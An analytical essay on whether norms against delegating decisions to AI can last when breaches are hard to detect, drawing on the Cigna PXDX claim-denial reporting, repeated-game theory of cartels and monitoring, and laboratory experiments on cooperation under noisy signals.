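# Can a norm against delegating decisions to AI survive if no one can see it broken?

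## What the norm forbids, and what it would mean to see it broken

A norm against AI delegation is a shared rule that people, not AI systems, must make certain kinds of decisions. Some of these norms are law. In many American states, for example, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Others are conference policies or workplace customs. People who follow these norms give up something that would save them time or money, and an outsider often cannot tell from the finished decision whether they did so. Research on repeated games, cartels and shared resources suggests that such restraint lasts where breaches are easy to see, but it is much less clear what happens where they stay hidden.

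In 2023, for example, the investigative newsroom ProPublica described a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, at the American insurer Cigna. The software compares each claim with a list of tests and the illnesses for which Cigna accepts them, and flags the mismatches. According to former employees, the company's medical directors then signed the refusals in batches without opening a patient file. "We literally click and submit," one said. Internal records showed over 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. The refusal letter carried a doctor's signature. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that the process let its doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. PXDX is a matching list more than ten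 years old, not a learning model, so it hardly counts as AI. But outsiders would see the same thing if a modern language model did the flagging.

### Who settles the outcome

On paper, doctors refused those 300,000 claims, but if the former employees are right, the list determined the outcome. AI delegation means letting an AI system settle a decision, whether or not a person formally signs it. A rough test is to hold the facts of the case fixed and suppose that the system had given the opposite answer. If the outcome would have changed too, whatever the file contained, then the system settled the decision.

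*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation more broadly, to include transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. At Cigna, according to the former employees, the software got the power to decide, but the doctor whose name was on the letter kept the responsibility. A definition that required both to be transferred would miss cases like this, which are the hardest to see.

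Assistance and advice leave the decision to a person. A program assists when it retrieves documents or tidies a paragraph, and advises when it proposes an answer that somebody then weighs. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) give the example of a judge who considers a defendant's risk score alongside her own legal reasoning and her impression of the case. She may be influenced by the score without being bound by it. Their example of a surgeon is harder to classify. An augmented-reality display marks tissue boundaries that he could not otherwise perceive. He decides where to cut, but if the display misplaced a boundary, he would probably cut in the wrong place. Delegation comes in degrees, so a norm against it has to specify how much it forbids.

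The former Cigna employees described nominal human review, in which a person approves the machine's output without examining the case or being in a position to change it. Baum and Laux point out that a mandatory sign-off is still a "gate, however routine", because nothing takes effect without it. Every refusal therefore requires the click, but the click does not decide the outcome. They add that clicking "approve" without genuine judgment does not make someone an overseer. According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, a reviewer would need the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the output. At 1.2 seconds a case, a reviewer lacks at least the time.

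A reviewer who accepts the machine's recommendation 98 times out of 100 may or may not be delegating. She may read every file and find only two mistakes because the machine is good. Or she may read nothing and reject a recommendation now and then to look diligent. The override rate is the same in both cases, but she is delegating only in the second. A very low rate is a reason to look closer, but whether she is delegating depends on what she does when the machine is wrong.

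A machine can also decide cases by choosing which ones a person sees. If an employer gets 1,000 applications and a program discards 950, a recruiter who carefully reads the other 50 decides only those. Binns and Veale (2021) raise this problem in *Is That Your Final Decision?* for European data protection law, which restricts significant decisions that are solely automated. They note that an early automated step can foreclose an outcome despite later human input, which makes it unclear where "the decision" sits. The EU's Court of Justice has partly addressed this by holding, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Whoever writes a norm therefore has to name the outcomes it reserves for people. For example, Cigna said that PXDX approves correctly coded claims automatically, which doesn't break a rule that reserves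 only refusals for doctors.

The last case is an employee who secretly consults a chatbot. Whether she has delegated a decision depends on what she does with the reply, not on whether she hides it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno would not count a request for background information as delegation, but they would count adopting the system's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought. She could do both in the same chat within a minute. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) drew the same line in its 2026 rules for peer reviewers. Under the more permissive of its two policies, a reviewer may ask a language model to explain a concept in the submitted paper or to polish the finished review. She may not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, because that would be "delegation of judgement and critique".

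Even permitted help somewhat affects the result. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though the people kept the final say. A norm against delegation does not forbid this influence, because it would then have to forbid the tools altogether, as ICML's stricter policy does.

### What a norm is, and why anyone wants this one

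The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and social sanctions typically keep them in place. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* distinguishes norms from rules. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) traces the difference mainly to the "or else", the part of a rule that states what happens to the offender. Here "norm" covers both, because a hidden breach raises the same difficulty for a statute as for a custom.

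According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to conform to a norm if they believe that others conform and that others think they ought to. When nobody can see who is delegating, people have little evidence of what others do. They may abandon a norm because of a rumour when most of their colleagues still follow it, or keep following one that most colleagues dropped long ago.

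A breach is delegating a decision that the norm reserves for people, whether or not the decision is correct. A doctor breaches the norm by signing a refusal unread, even if the refusal is justified, but not by making the wrong decision after studying the file.

There are reasons to want such a norm even if the AI may be right. Regulators told ProPublica that insurers' doctors should examine the records and use their expertise, which helps avoid unfair denials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a much broader reason in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Officials apply the law with some discretion, for example, and soldiers can refuse an order. As AI takes over such work, the systems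 depend less on people, and a protection that hardly anyone notices weakens. This can happen without any AI seizing power. Each firm or ministry only has to find, case by case, that the AI decides better or faster, and those that keep strict human oversight lose ground to those that give it up. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their thesis is contested (*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind it), but one can want doctors to examine the records without accepting any of it.

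Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight and cultural norms in favour of human agency among the possible remedies, but they consider such limits mostly stopgaps. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and companies may delegate "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". They also propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. That is sensible, but somebody would have to be able to identify those decisions, and the 300,000 signed refusals would have been counted as human decisions.

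### Four questions about seeing

Observability is how well someone able to respond to a breach can learn that it occurred and who committed it. It is more useful to consider its parts separately than to treat it as one quantity, as people tend to do.

Delegation can leave records inside an organization even when outsiders see only the result. At Cigna, medical directors received a monthly spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes to study delegation through similar traces of what users inspect, revise and take back while they work with the system. These traces can reveal things that a signature hides. Someone who delegates a great deal but steps in promptly when it goes wrong may be overseeing better than someone who delegates little and inspects nothing. But whoever runs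 the software holds the traces, and the person affected receives only a letter. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, contested Cigna's refusal to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The appeal corrected the result on the basis of the medical record, so nobody had to ask how long the doctor who signed the first letter had looked at his claim.

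An observer may not be able to tell who broke the norm. Van Terheyden's letter named a doctor, but she was working through a process her employer had designed, and one could fairly call the company the breacher. When an employee secretly uses a chatbot, the decision goes out in the employer's name, but the employee is at fault. Sometimes an observer cannot even tell whether there was a rule to break. ICML may assign a reviewer who is under the total ban to a paper whose authors accept the permissive policy, and it tells only the reviewer which policy applies. If those authors recognise a chatbot's phrasing in the review, they cannot tell whether it is a violation or permitted polishing.

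A breach of the norm can be common knowledge in one office and invisible everywhere else. Colleagues may see the decision-maker's screen. Rivals see prices and perhaps staffing, regulators see what firms file or what inspectors ask for, and the people affected see only the outcome of their own case.

Someone who sees the norm broken may still be unable or unwilling to act. The former Cigna doctors who objected to the system would not give their names because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements. Patients could appeal only for themselves, and the company estimated that 5% would. Maryland's insurance regulator does have powers, but it was responding to a reporter's description. Rivals who learn that a competitor delegates may well do the same, since insurance executives said that similar systems had existed throughout the industry. Even an observer who can punish has a reason not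 to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, punishing usually burdens the punisher while everyone shares the benefit.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for pessimism takes four steps.

1. Each actor gains by delegating.
2. Restraint therefore lasts only if others are likely enough to detect a breach and punish it.
3. AI delegation is hard to detect.
4. So the norm fails unless someone makes delegation visible, or regulates something visible in its place.

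Cigna's estimates illustrate the gain in step 1. Former executives said that the usual process for denying a medical claim can cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims was cheaper than denying them. PXDX made denying them cheaper. When Cigna considered adding a single nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs. An employee who uses a chatbot may save an hour. Delegating won't bring a gain everywhere, but no norm is needed to keep people from using a machine that makes worse decisions and saves no money or time.

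Step 2 would be false if people kept following the norm for years in settings where they knew nobody could catch them. This is a real possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people often go on conforming when completely anonymous, although it also says that someone who expects everyone else to cooperate may be tempted not to cooperate when unmonitored. But a company with a budget to meet may not behave like an anonymous individual with a conscience.

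Step 3 would be false if outsiders could reliably identify the decisions a machine had settled, from the decisions themselves or from records they can obtain, without accusing many people who complied. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe people's exchanges with language models as "largely private and unobserved", which supports the step for chatbots. The same privacy limits what anyone can claim about the damage so far. Most of the studies they review measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and the two researchers conclude that the evidence does not yet establish widespread delegation in their strong sense.

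Step 4 is not quite secure even if the other three hold, because detection matters only while breaking the norm brings a gain, and someone could reduce that gain instead. Kulveit and colleagues mention taxing AI-generated revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors. The subsidy would make restraint cheaper without anyone having to catch a breach, though the tax office would still need to know which revenue AI had generated.

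## How the chance of detection limits restraint

Step 2 of the argument leaves open how likely detection and punishment have to be. We can work this out with a little algebra, which also shows that false alarms can end a norm even when everyone is following it.

### A single decision and an outside penalty

Take an actor who faces one decision, and an authority that can punish a breach. Let g be the temptation, meaning what the actor gains by breaching while the others comply. Let q be the chance that a breach raises an alarm, and L the loss that follows an alarm. An actor who weighs only gains and losses complies if

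g ≤ qL

Cigna expected to save roughly $2.4 million a year by adding the nerve test. Suppose a rule had forbidden this. If a breach had a one in ten chance of being detected each year, the penalty would have to be at least $24 million to deter the company. If the chance were one in a hundred, the penalty would have to be at least $240 million. In principle, a large enough penalty makes up for poor detection, but penalties are limited in practice. An employee can lose her job only once, and a regulator would have trouble defending a fine of a hundred times the gain.

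An actor who complies may still be accused. If the chance of such a false alarm is p, compliance costs pL on average. Deterrence therefore depends on how much a violation raises the chance of being accused, and the condition becomes g ≤ (q−p)L. A false-alarm rate of 5% would double the fine needed from $24 million to $48 million. If actors who comply are accused as often as those who don't, no fine deters violations.

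### When the only penalty is losing the norm

Often nobody outside the group can or does fine those who break the norm. The only deterrent is then the risk that the norm will collapse, because colleagues who conclude that others are delegating may start to delegate too. This risk deters only actors who would rather have everyone comply than nobody. Peer reviewers may have that preference, since they are also authors who want a person to read their papers. Insurers may not, because if they all let software refuse claims, each saves money and the patients bear the cost. Restraint among insurers would therefore depend mostly on the outside penalty L.

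For a group that does value its norm, suppose that each actor earns 1 per period while the norm holds and 0 after it collapses, and that any alarm, true or false, ends it for good. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an actor gives to next period's payoff relative to this one's. Let V be the total value to an actor of a norm that still stands. An actor who complies gets 1 now, and with probability 1−p faces the same prospect again next period:

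V = 1 + δ(1−p)V, so V = 1/(1−δ(1−p))

An actor who breaches once gets 1+g now, but the norm survives only with probability 1−q. The breach has added q−p to the chance of losing a future worth δV. The actor therefore complies if

g ≤ δ(q−p)/(1−δ(1−p))

We only need to check whether an actor would gain from breaching the norm once. The actor faces the same situation in every period in which the norm stands, so if a single breach brings no gain, repeated breaches won't either.

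With δ = 0.9 and no false alarms, the norm is worth 10 times its per-period value to each actor. If a breach raises an alarm with probability q = 0.3, it puts 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7 at risk, so the norm withstands a temptation of up to 2.7 times its per-period value. If the chance of a false alarm, p, is 0.05, that limit drops to about 1.55. A breach then adds only 0.25 to the chance of collapse, and the norm is worth only 6.9 because it will probably collapse before long whatever the actor does. If every breach raised an alarm and nothing else did, the limit would be δ/(1−δ), which is 9 here. Rojas's *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* gives the same condition for a cartel whose members can see what the others produce.

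The limit also depends heavily on patience. With q still at 0.3, the largest temptation that the norm withstands is:

| Discount factor δ | No false alarms | False alarms in 5% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 2.70 | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 29.70 | 4.16 |

Without false alarms, patient enough actors can resist any temptation. With false alarms, the largest temptation they can resist is q/p − 1, however patient they are, which is 5 in this example. When actors are very patient, restraint therefore depends on the ratio of true to false alarms. A detector that catches 30% of breaches and accuses 5% of the innocent supports less restraint among such actors than one that catches 10% and accuses 1%, which raises the limit to 9.

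A low δ can mean that people doubt the norm will last, as well as that they are short-sighted. Suppose that reviewers with a δ of 0.9 come to expect a 30% chance each year that the conference will drop its ban on chatbots, perhaps because chatbots keep getting better. Their effective δ is then 0.63, and the norm withstands a temptation of only about 0.39, down from 1.55. People may therefore start to delegate well before anyone repeals the rule.

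### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed why a group might have to do something like ending a norm after any alarm, even though some alarms are false. They studied cartels whose members cannot see one another's output.

In their model, the members agree to produce little so that the price stays high. Each then chooses its output in secret, but all can see the market price. The price falls if a member overproduces, but it also falls when demand is weak, and the members can't tell which happened. They therefore agree on a trigger price and keep production low as long as the market price stays above it. If the price falls below it, they go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement.

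A member who overproduces makes more money today but makes a price war more likely. If the members have chosen the trigger price and the length of the war well, cheating isn't profitable and nobody cheats. Every low price is then the result of weak demand, and the members can work this out, but they have to fight the price war anyway. If they skipped it because weak demand was surely to blame, each member could overproduce and rely on the same excuse. As Rojas puts it, the threat is credible only if the members punish themselves and their rivals when demand is low. Price wars hold the cartel together in this model, though economists had earlier taken them as a sign that a cartel had failed.

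The same reasoning applies to a norm against AI delegation that people police with a noisy signal. For example, a conference's reviewers might see only what share of all reviews sound as if a chatbot wrote them. That share may rise because reviewers are delegating their judgment, or because more of them are using a permitted tool to polish their English. If reviewers refrain from delegating only while that share stays low, the norm will break down from time to time even when they all follow it. With the worked example's 5% false-alarm rate, the first breakdown comes after 20 periods on average.

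A temporary breakdown of the norm can be enough to deter breaches. If the temptation equals 1, with δ = 0.9, q = 0.3 and p = 0.05 as before, a suspension of eight periods deters them, while one of seven is slightly too short. With an eight-period suspension, the norm holds about 71% of the time. But it is doubtful that people who had stopped following a norm against delegation would resume it on schedule. A cartel can cut its output again next month, but an agency that has bought the software and let its caseworkers go may find it expensive to return to human decisions.

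The best-known field evidence, from an 1880s cartel of American railroads called the Joint Executive Committee, fits Green and Porter's model only in part. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reviews the research on the cartel. Several economists found that the railroads switched between periods of high prices and price wars. But when Glenn Ellison tested the model on the cartel's records in 1994, he estimated that the price wars were too weak a threat to deter cheating, and he found signs of secret price cuts. The railroads apparently cheated, which nobody does in the model, although their prices were closer to the monopoly level than earlier researchers had thought.

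### The best that a group can do

Green and Porter described one way to run a cartel, which may not be the best. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that the best symmetric arrangements in the same model are very simple. Firms use only two levels of output, and they need only two sets of prices to decide when to switch between them.

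The three economists later extended the method to repeated games in general in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti 1990), using a property they call self-generation. A set of payoffs is self-generating if players can deliver each payoff in it by acting in their own interest today and promising one another a payoff from the same set for the rest of the game. Players can sustain every payoff in such a set. This turns an endless game into a series of one-period problems. Pearce and colleagues also showed that, under certain conditions, an efficient arrangement is "bang-bang", meaning that after any history, the payoffs players can expect from then on are at an extreme of what is sustainable.

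Aoyagi and Fréchette consider two players who face the same choice and see the same noisy signal. The players sustain the highest payoff by cooperating fully until the signal falls below a threshold, then never cooperating again. They should set that threshold as low as they can while still deterring a breach. So in theory, under the best norm, players ignore moderately bad signs and respond to very bad ones with the harshest penalty available.

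Even the best arrangement has a cost, which is easy to calculate for a simple alarm. To deter a breach, an alarm must cost each actor at least g/(q−p), since a breach makes the alarm only q−p more likely. False alarms impose that loss on faithful actors with probability p. Per period, then, the norm costs them

gp/(q−p)

With a temptation of 1 and the usual numbers, this comes to 0.2, a fifth of the norm's value. The discount factor does not appear in the expression, so greater patience doesn't recover any of that loss. The calculation applies when an alarm hurts everyone, as in a price war. A group that knows who broke the norm can punish the violator alone, which is one reason attribution matters.

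Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit that holds for any arrangement, however ingenious:

gain from breaching ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance )

Detectability measures how much a breach changes the odds of the various signals that people might see. For an alarm that either sounds or doesn't, it equals (q−p)²/(p(1−p)), or about 1.3 when q = 0.3 and p = 0.05. Payoff variance measures how much an actor's payoff varies as the game goes on. It appears in the formula because an actor who does equally well whatever the signals are has no reason from them to comply. All these quantities are averages over the whole game, so a group can make incentives very strong at one moment only by making them weaker at others.

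Patience is a poor substitute for monitoring because detectability depends on the square of q−p. Suppose the chance of detecting a breach falls from 0.3 to 0.1 while the chance of a false alarm stays at 0.05. The gap between the two chances shrinks to a fifth, so detectability shrinks to a twenty-fifth. If payoff variance stays the same, the group can make up for this only if δ/(1−δ), roughly the number of future periods that count, rises from 9 to 225, which means raising the discount factor from 0.9 to about 0.996.

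Pooling the evidence doesn't help either. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved their result for a setting in which a neutral mediator collects every signal and privately advises each player what to do. This arrangement allows at least as much cooperation as any other with the same information. A conference that gathered all its reviewers' suspicions would therefore still face the same limit. To get past it, the conference would need new information, or reviewers with less to gain from breaking the norm. The bound applies to players who reward and punish one another only through their later play, so it does not cover a regulator with large fines.

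When detectability is low enough relative to 1−δ, players behave almost as if each round were their last. Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse. Players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to permanent non-cooperation if everyone sees the same signals, each player's action produces its own separate signal, and detectability is high enough relative to 1−δ. Even then, they may not cooperate, because permanent non-cooperation is also an equilibrium.

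### Cooperation under noise in the laboratory

Cartels and people who secretly delegate don't reveal how likely they are to be caught, so economists have tested the theory on students playing for small sums. Aoyagi and Fréchette had 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation paid 25 points each and mutual defection 16. A player who defected against a cooperator got 28 and left the other with 15. The temptation to defect against a cooperator was therefore small, at 3 points, a third of the 9 points each player gained from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The game ended with probability 0.1 after each round, which gives future payoffs the same weight as a δ of 0.9.

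In most versions, the players did not see each other's choices. They saw a noisy number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. Aoyagi and Fréchette varied the noise and compared what the pairs earned with the most they could earn in any symmetric equilibrium. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff from constant mutual defection and 1 is the payoff from constant mutual cooperation.

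| What players saw after each round | Highest payoff in theory | Observed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual choice | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Signal with low noise (standard deviation 1.4) | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Signal with medium noise (5.7) | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Signal with high noise (14.1) | 0 | 0.47 |
| The partner's actual choice, but a new partner every round | 0 | 0.42 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.27 |

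As the theory predicts, more noise meant less cooperation, and each drop from the first row to the fourth is statistically significant. At the highest noise level, a very low signal is only about 1.2 times as likely after one player defects as after both cooperate. That difference is too small to deter even a temptation of a third, however patient the players are. With experience, players learned to cooperate where the theory allows cooperation and to defect where it doesn't. By the last game, 85% cooperated in the first round when the theory allows it, compared with only 41% when it doesn't.

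When there was little noise, the students cooperated less than they could have sustained in theory, and when there was a lot, they cooperated more than self-interest can explain. In the last row, which comes closest to a norm whose breaches nobody can see, the pairs still achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. This counts against a strict reading of step 2, but I wouldn't base a policy on it.

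Aoyagi and Fréchette attribute the high figures in the bottom rows to the payoffs, which favoured cooperation. In two comparable experiments with less favourable payoffs and changing partners, cooperation ended at about 5% and almost 0%.

Rojas reached a similar result with a design closer to Green and Porter's model. In 2008, 288 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst played 33 rounds in fixed pairs, each choosing a low or a high output while demand varied at random between weak, medium and strong. In one version, players learned after each round what demand had been, so they could work out what their partner had chosen. In another, they saw only their own profit, which often left the partner's choice unclear. For example, a player who chose low output and earned 2.10 could not tell whether the partner had also chosen low output when demand was weak or had chosen high output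 when demand was medium.

In a version of the game where the temptation was about 1.26 times the value of cooperating, both players chose low output in 59% of cases when they could work out their partner's choice and 31% when they could not. With a temptation of about 0.64 times that value, the figures were 71% and 41%. Removing the players' ability to check on each other reduced collusion by about 30 percentage points in both versions, while halving the temptation raised it by only 10 to 12 points. Knowing demand in advance did not help the players collude, and with the larger temptation it made collusion somewhat rarer.

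Delayed information may weaken restraint less than imprecise information does. Aoyagi and Fréchette cite a 1999 experiment by Cason and Khan in which people contributed to a shared good. Some learned immediately what others had given and some learned later, but the two groups' contributions did not differ significantly. If that carried over to AI delegation, an accurate audit a year later might deter about as well as an immediate one. However, one experiment with students is weak evidence, and in the theory a delayed punishment deters less.

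### How people respond to a bad sign

People also punish differently from the way the theory recommends. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, most play fitted a simple rule of cooperating if the latest signal was above some threshold and defecting otherwise. A player who follows this rule returns to cooperation as soon as the signal recovers, whereas under the best arrangement in theory, players never return. In Rojas's experiment, by contrast, permanent punishment fitted the data better than the temporary price wars for which Green and Porter's model is known. But his players also seemed to wait for a lower price than the theory predicted before they gave up on their partner.

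Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied this patience with bad signs directly. They had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with probability 7/8. In the main versions, the computer randomly reversed a player's choice one time in eight. The partner saw the resulting move but not whether the player had intended it, much as a colleague might see a careless review without knowing whether a chatbot or a tired person wrote it.

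In the version with the largest temptation, twice the value of mutual cooperation, no cooperative equilibrium exists, and people cooperated 32% of the time. In the three versions with smaller temptations, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. After a partner's first defection, players in those three versions still cooperated in 63% to 77% of cases, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without noise. Many said afterwards that they had given the partner the benefit of the doubt. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the successful strategies were lenient in this way, and that many also returned to cooperating after a punishment. With the smallest temptation, an error rate of one in sixteen did not reduce cooperation, which was 82%, compared with 78% without errors. At an error rate of one in eight, it fell to 59%. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*,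 lists one repeat of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

Leniency makes a norm last longer but leaves it weaker against temptation. In the worked example, with δ = 0.9, q = 0.3 and p = 0.05, a norm that everyone follows lasts 20 periods on average if the group abandons it after one alarm, and 420 if the group waits for alarms in two consecutive periods. Under the lenient rule, someone who delegates all the time, as an employer with installed software would, still sets off two alarms in a row after about 14 periods. But an actor who breaches only after a quiet period, and behaves after each alarm, runs very little risk of doing so. The norm deters this actor only if the temptation is no larger than about 0.1, compared with 1.55 under the one-alarm rule.

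## Why the number of actors, attribution and the size of the gain matter

The calculations so far covered one actor whose conduct sets off the alarm, but most norms bind many actors at once. Adding actors weakens a norm badly if every alarm hurts everyone, but it hardly matters if the group can tell who set off the alarm and punishes only that actor.

### From one actor to ten

Keep the earlier numbers, with δ = 0.9, a 30% chance that a breach raises an alarm and a 5% chance that a complying actor raises a false one. Now suppose that there are ten actors, that each can set off an alarm independently of the others, and that any alarm ends the norm for all of them. Even if all ten comply, a period passes without an alarm with a probability of only 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To each actor, the norm is then worth

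V = 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.599) ≈ 2.17

instead of 6.9. If one actor breaches, the chance of a quiet period drops to 0.7 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.44. The breach therefore adds about 0.16 to the chance of collapse, not 0.25 as before, because a false alarm about somebody else might have ended the norm anyway. The largest temptation that the norm withstands is

0.9 × 0.158 × 2.17 ≈ 0.31

compared with 1.55 for a single actor. For n actors, the condition is

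g ≤ δ(q−p)(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1−δ(1−p)ⁿ)

| Number of actors | Average life of a norm that everyone follows | Largest temptation it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 periods | 1.55 |
| 2 | 10.3 periods | 1.14 |
| 5 | 4.4 periods | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.5 periods | 0.31 |
| 50 | 1.1 periods | 0.02 |

With ten actors, patience doesn't help much. The limit approaches only 0.39 as δ approaches 1, whereas for one actor it approaches 5. The group can do slightly better by giving up the norm only when two or more alarms sound in the same period. Ten actors with a δ of 0.9 can then resist a temptation of about 0.38.

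### When the group knows who did it

If each alarm instead identifies the actor who set it off, and the group excludes only that actor and lets a newcomer in, a member has to worry only about her own alarms. Membership is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 6.9, and a breach adds 0.25 to the risk of losing it, so the limit returns to 0.9 × 0.25 × 6.9 ≈ 1.55. This calculation doesn't include the number of actors, so the limit is the same for ten actors as for ten thousand.

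This assumes that exclusion hurts the excluded actor. A conference can bar a reviewer from submitting papers, but insurers can't expel a competitor from the market, so only a regulator could punish an insurer this way. It also assumes that the alarm identifies the right actor. If half of the alarms pick one of the ten actors at random, the limit falls to about 0.84. That is still well above 0.31, so even unreliable attribution helps.

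Economists have long known that a group loses some of what it could gain when it cannot tell who is at fault. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, studied two partners who share the proceeds of a project equally. Each sees whether the project succeeds, but not how hard the other works. The probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Each partner receives 1 if the project succeeds and bears a cost of c times the square of her own effort whether or not it does.

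With c = 2.8, partners who think only of the current round each earn 0.27 on average, and the most they could both earn is 0.36. Radner and colleagues proved that, however patient the partners are, their average payoff can't exceed 0.30 at any discount factor below 1. The partners reach 0.30 by both working so hard that the project is certain to succeed. A failure then proves that somebody slacked, and they stop cooperating for good. This avoids false alarms, but it requires them to work inefficiently hard.

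In Radner and colleagues' explanation of the loss, a partner whose effort is hidden needs a reward after a success as well as a punishment after a failure. If both partners' efforts are hidden, both need the reward at the same time, so on average they must earn less than the project could yield. If only one partner's effort is hidden, the other can pay for the reward out of her own share, and the loss nearly disappears when both are patient.

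In 1994, the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed when a group can avoid this waste. They proved a folk theorem, a result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose. It holds even if players see only a noisy public signal, as long as the signal can statistically distinguish one player's deviation from another's. A market price often can't, because it drops in the same way whichever firm overproduces. When the signal can, the group can take something from the likelier culprit and give it to the others.

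If the temptation in the worked example is 1, a fine of 4 deters a breach, because a breach makes the fine 25 percentage points more likely. An innocent member still pays the fine in 5% of periods, an average of 0.2 per period. But if the other members share the money, she receives the same average amount from their fines. The group then loses nothing overall from false alarms, whereas it lost a fifth of the norm's value when the punishment hit everyone. However, members would profit from accusing one another, so they must not be able to set off the alarm themselves.

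### Information per head

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, extended their earlier work on monitoring to large groups. They assume that each member's conduct is subject to some random error of its own, such as an honest reviewer's careless slip. They measure a signal by its channel capacity C, which is the most that it can reveal about what all the members did. For a group of N members, they proved that

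average gain from breaching ≤ K × √( δ/(1−δ) × C/N )

where K depends on the amount of error and the range of payoffs. The average is over members, so a few of them may have much more to gain. What matters is C/N, the information per head. An alarm that either sounds or doesn't carries at most one bit, which is a tenth of a bit per head for ten reviewers and a thousandth for 1,000. If the signal stays the same while the group grows, the number of future periods that count, roughly 1/(1−δ), has to grow at least in proportion.

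Without random error, a one-bit alarm would be enough to sustain the norm in a group of any size. It would sound whenever somebody breached and never otherwise, so each member would know that her own breach would end the norm. But if a thousand people each breach by accident now and then, the alarm will probably sound anyway, so one more breach makes almost no difference.

Information per member need not shrink as a group grows, as long as each member is watched separately. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of eBay and Airbnb, where each seller or host has their own rating. A group doesn't have to watch every member, either. They also found that random auditing, in which each member's result becomes public with some small probability, makes nearly the best possible use of a limited amount of information.

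Imagine 1,000 reviewers and a detector that flags 30% of delegated reviews and 5% of the others. When everyone complies, the detector flags 50 reviews on average, and chance typically moves the total by about 7 in either direction. One reviewer who delegates raises the expected total by 0.25. Suppose the conference sees only the total and abandons the norm for everybody whenever it passes some threshold. With δ = 0.9, even the best threshold, somewhere in the high fifties, deters delegation only if the temptation is no more than about 0.03.

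Now suppose that the conference checks 100 of the 1,000 at random with the same detector and excludes only those it flags. A breach adds 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 to the chance of exclusion, a complying reviewer's risk is 0.005, and the limit is

0.9 × 0.025 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.995) ≈ 0.22

which is more than six times as high, although the conference has looked at a tenth of the reviews. Checking about 15 reviewers would deter as well as watching the total for all 1,000.

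Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that when rewards and punishments move everyone's payoffs together, the patience needed for cooperation grows roughly exponentially with the size of the group. This holds even if the group sees every member's result perfectly, so better information doesn't solve this problem with collective punishment.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a large group that cooperates successfully is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-permitted cartel with more than 7,000 members and over 90% of Canadian production. The federation monitors its members' sales and can search a producer's sugar shack, impound the syrup, impose fines and ultimately have the farm seized. Sugaya and Wolitzky doubt that producers obey because they fear a price war. This is one case, not a test, and they call for experiments on whether targeted sanctions work so much better in large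 groups.

The number that matters is the number of members tempted to break the norm. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a market in which a seller is tempted to supply poor quality and the many buyers have no reason to misbehave. Monitoring the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. Similarly, a rule that doctors must review an insurer's refusals may protect millions of patients, but enforcing it requires monitoring only the insurer and its doctors.

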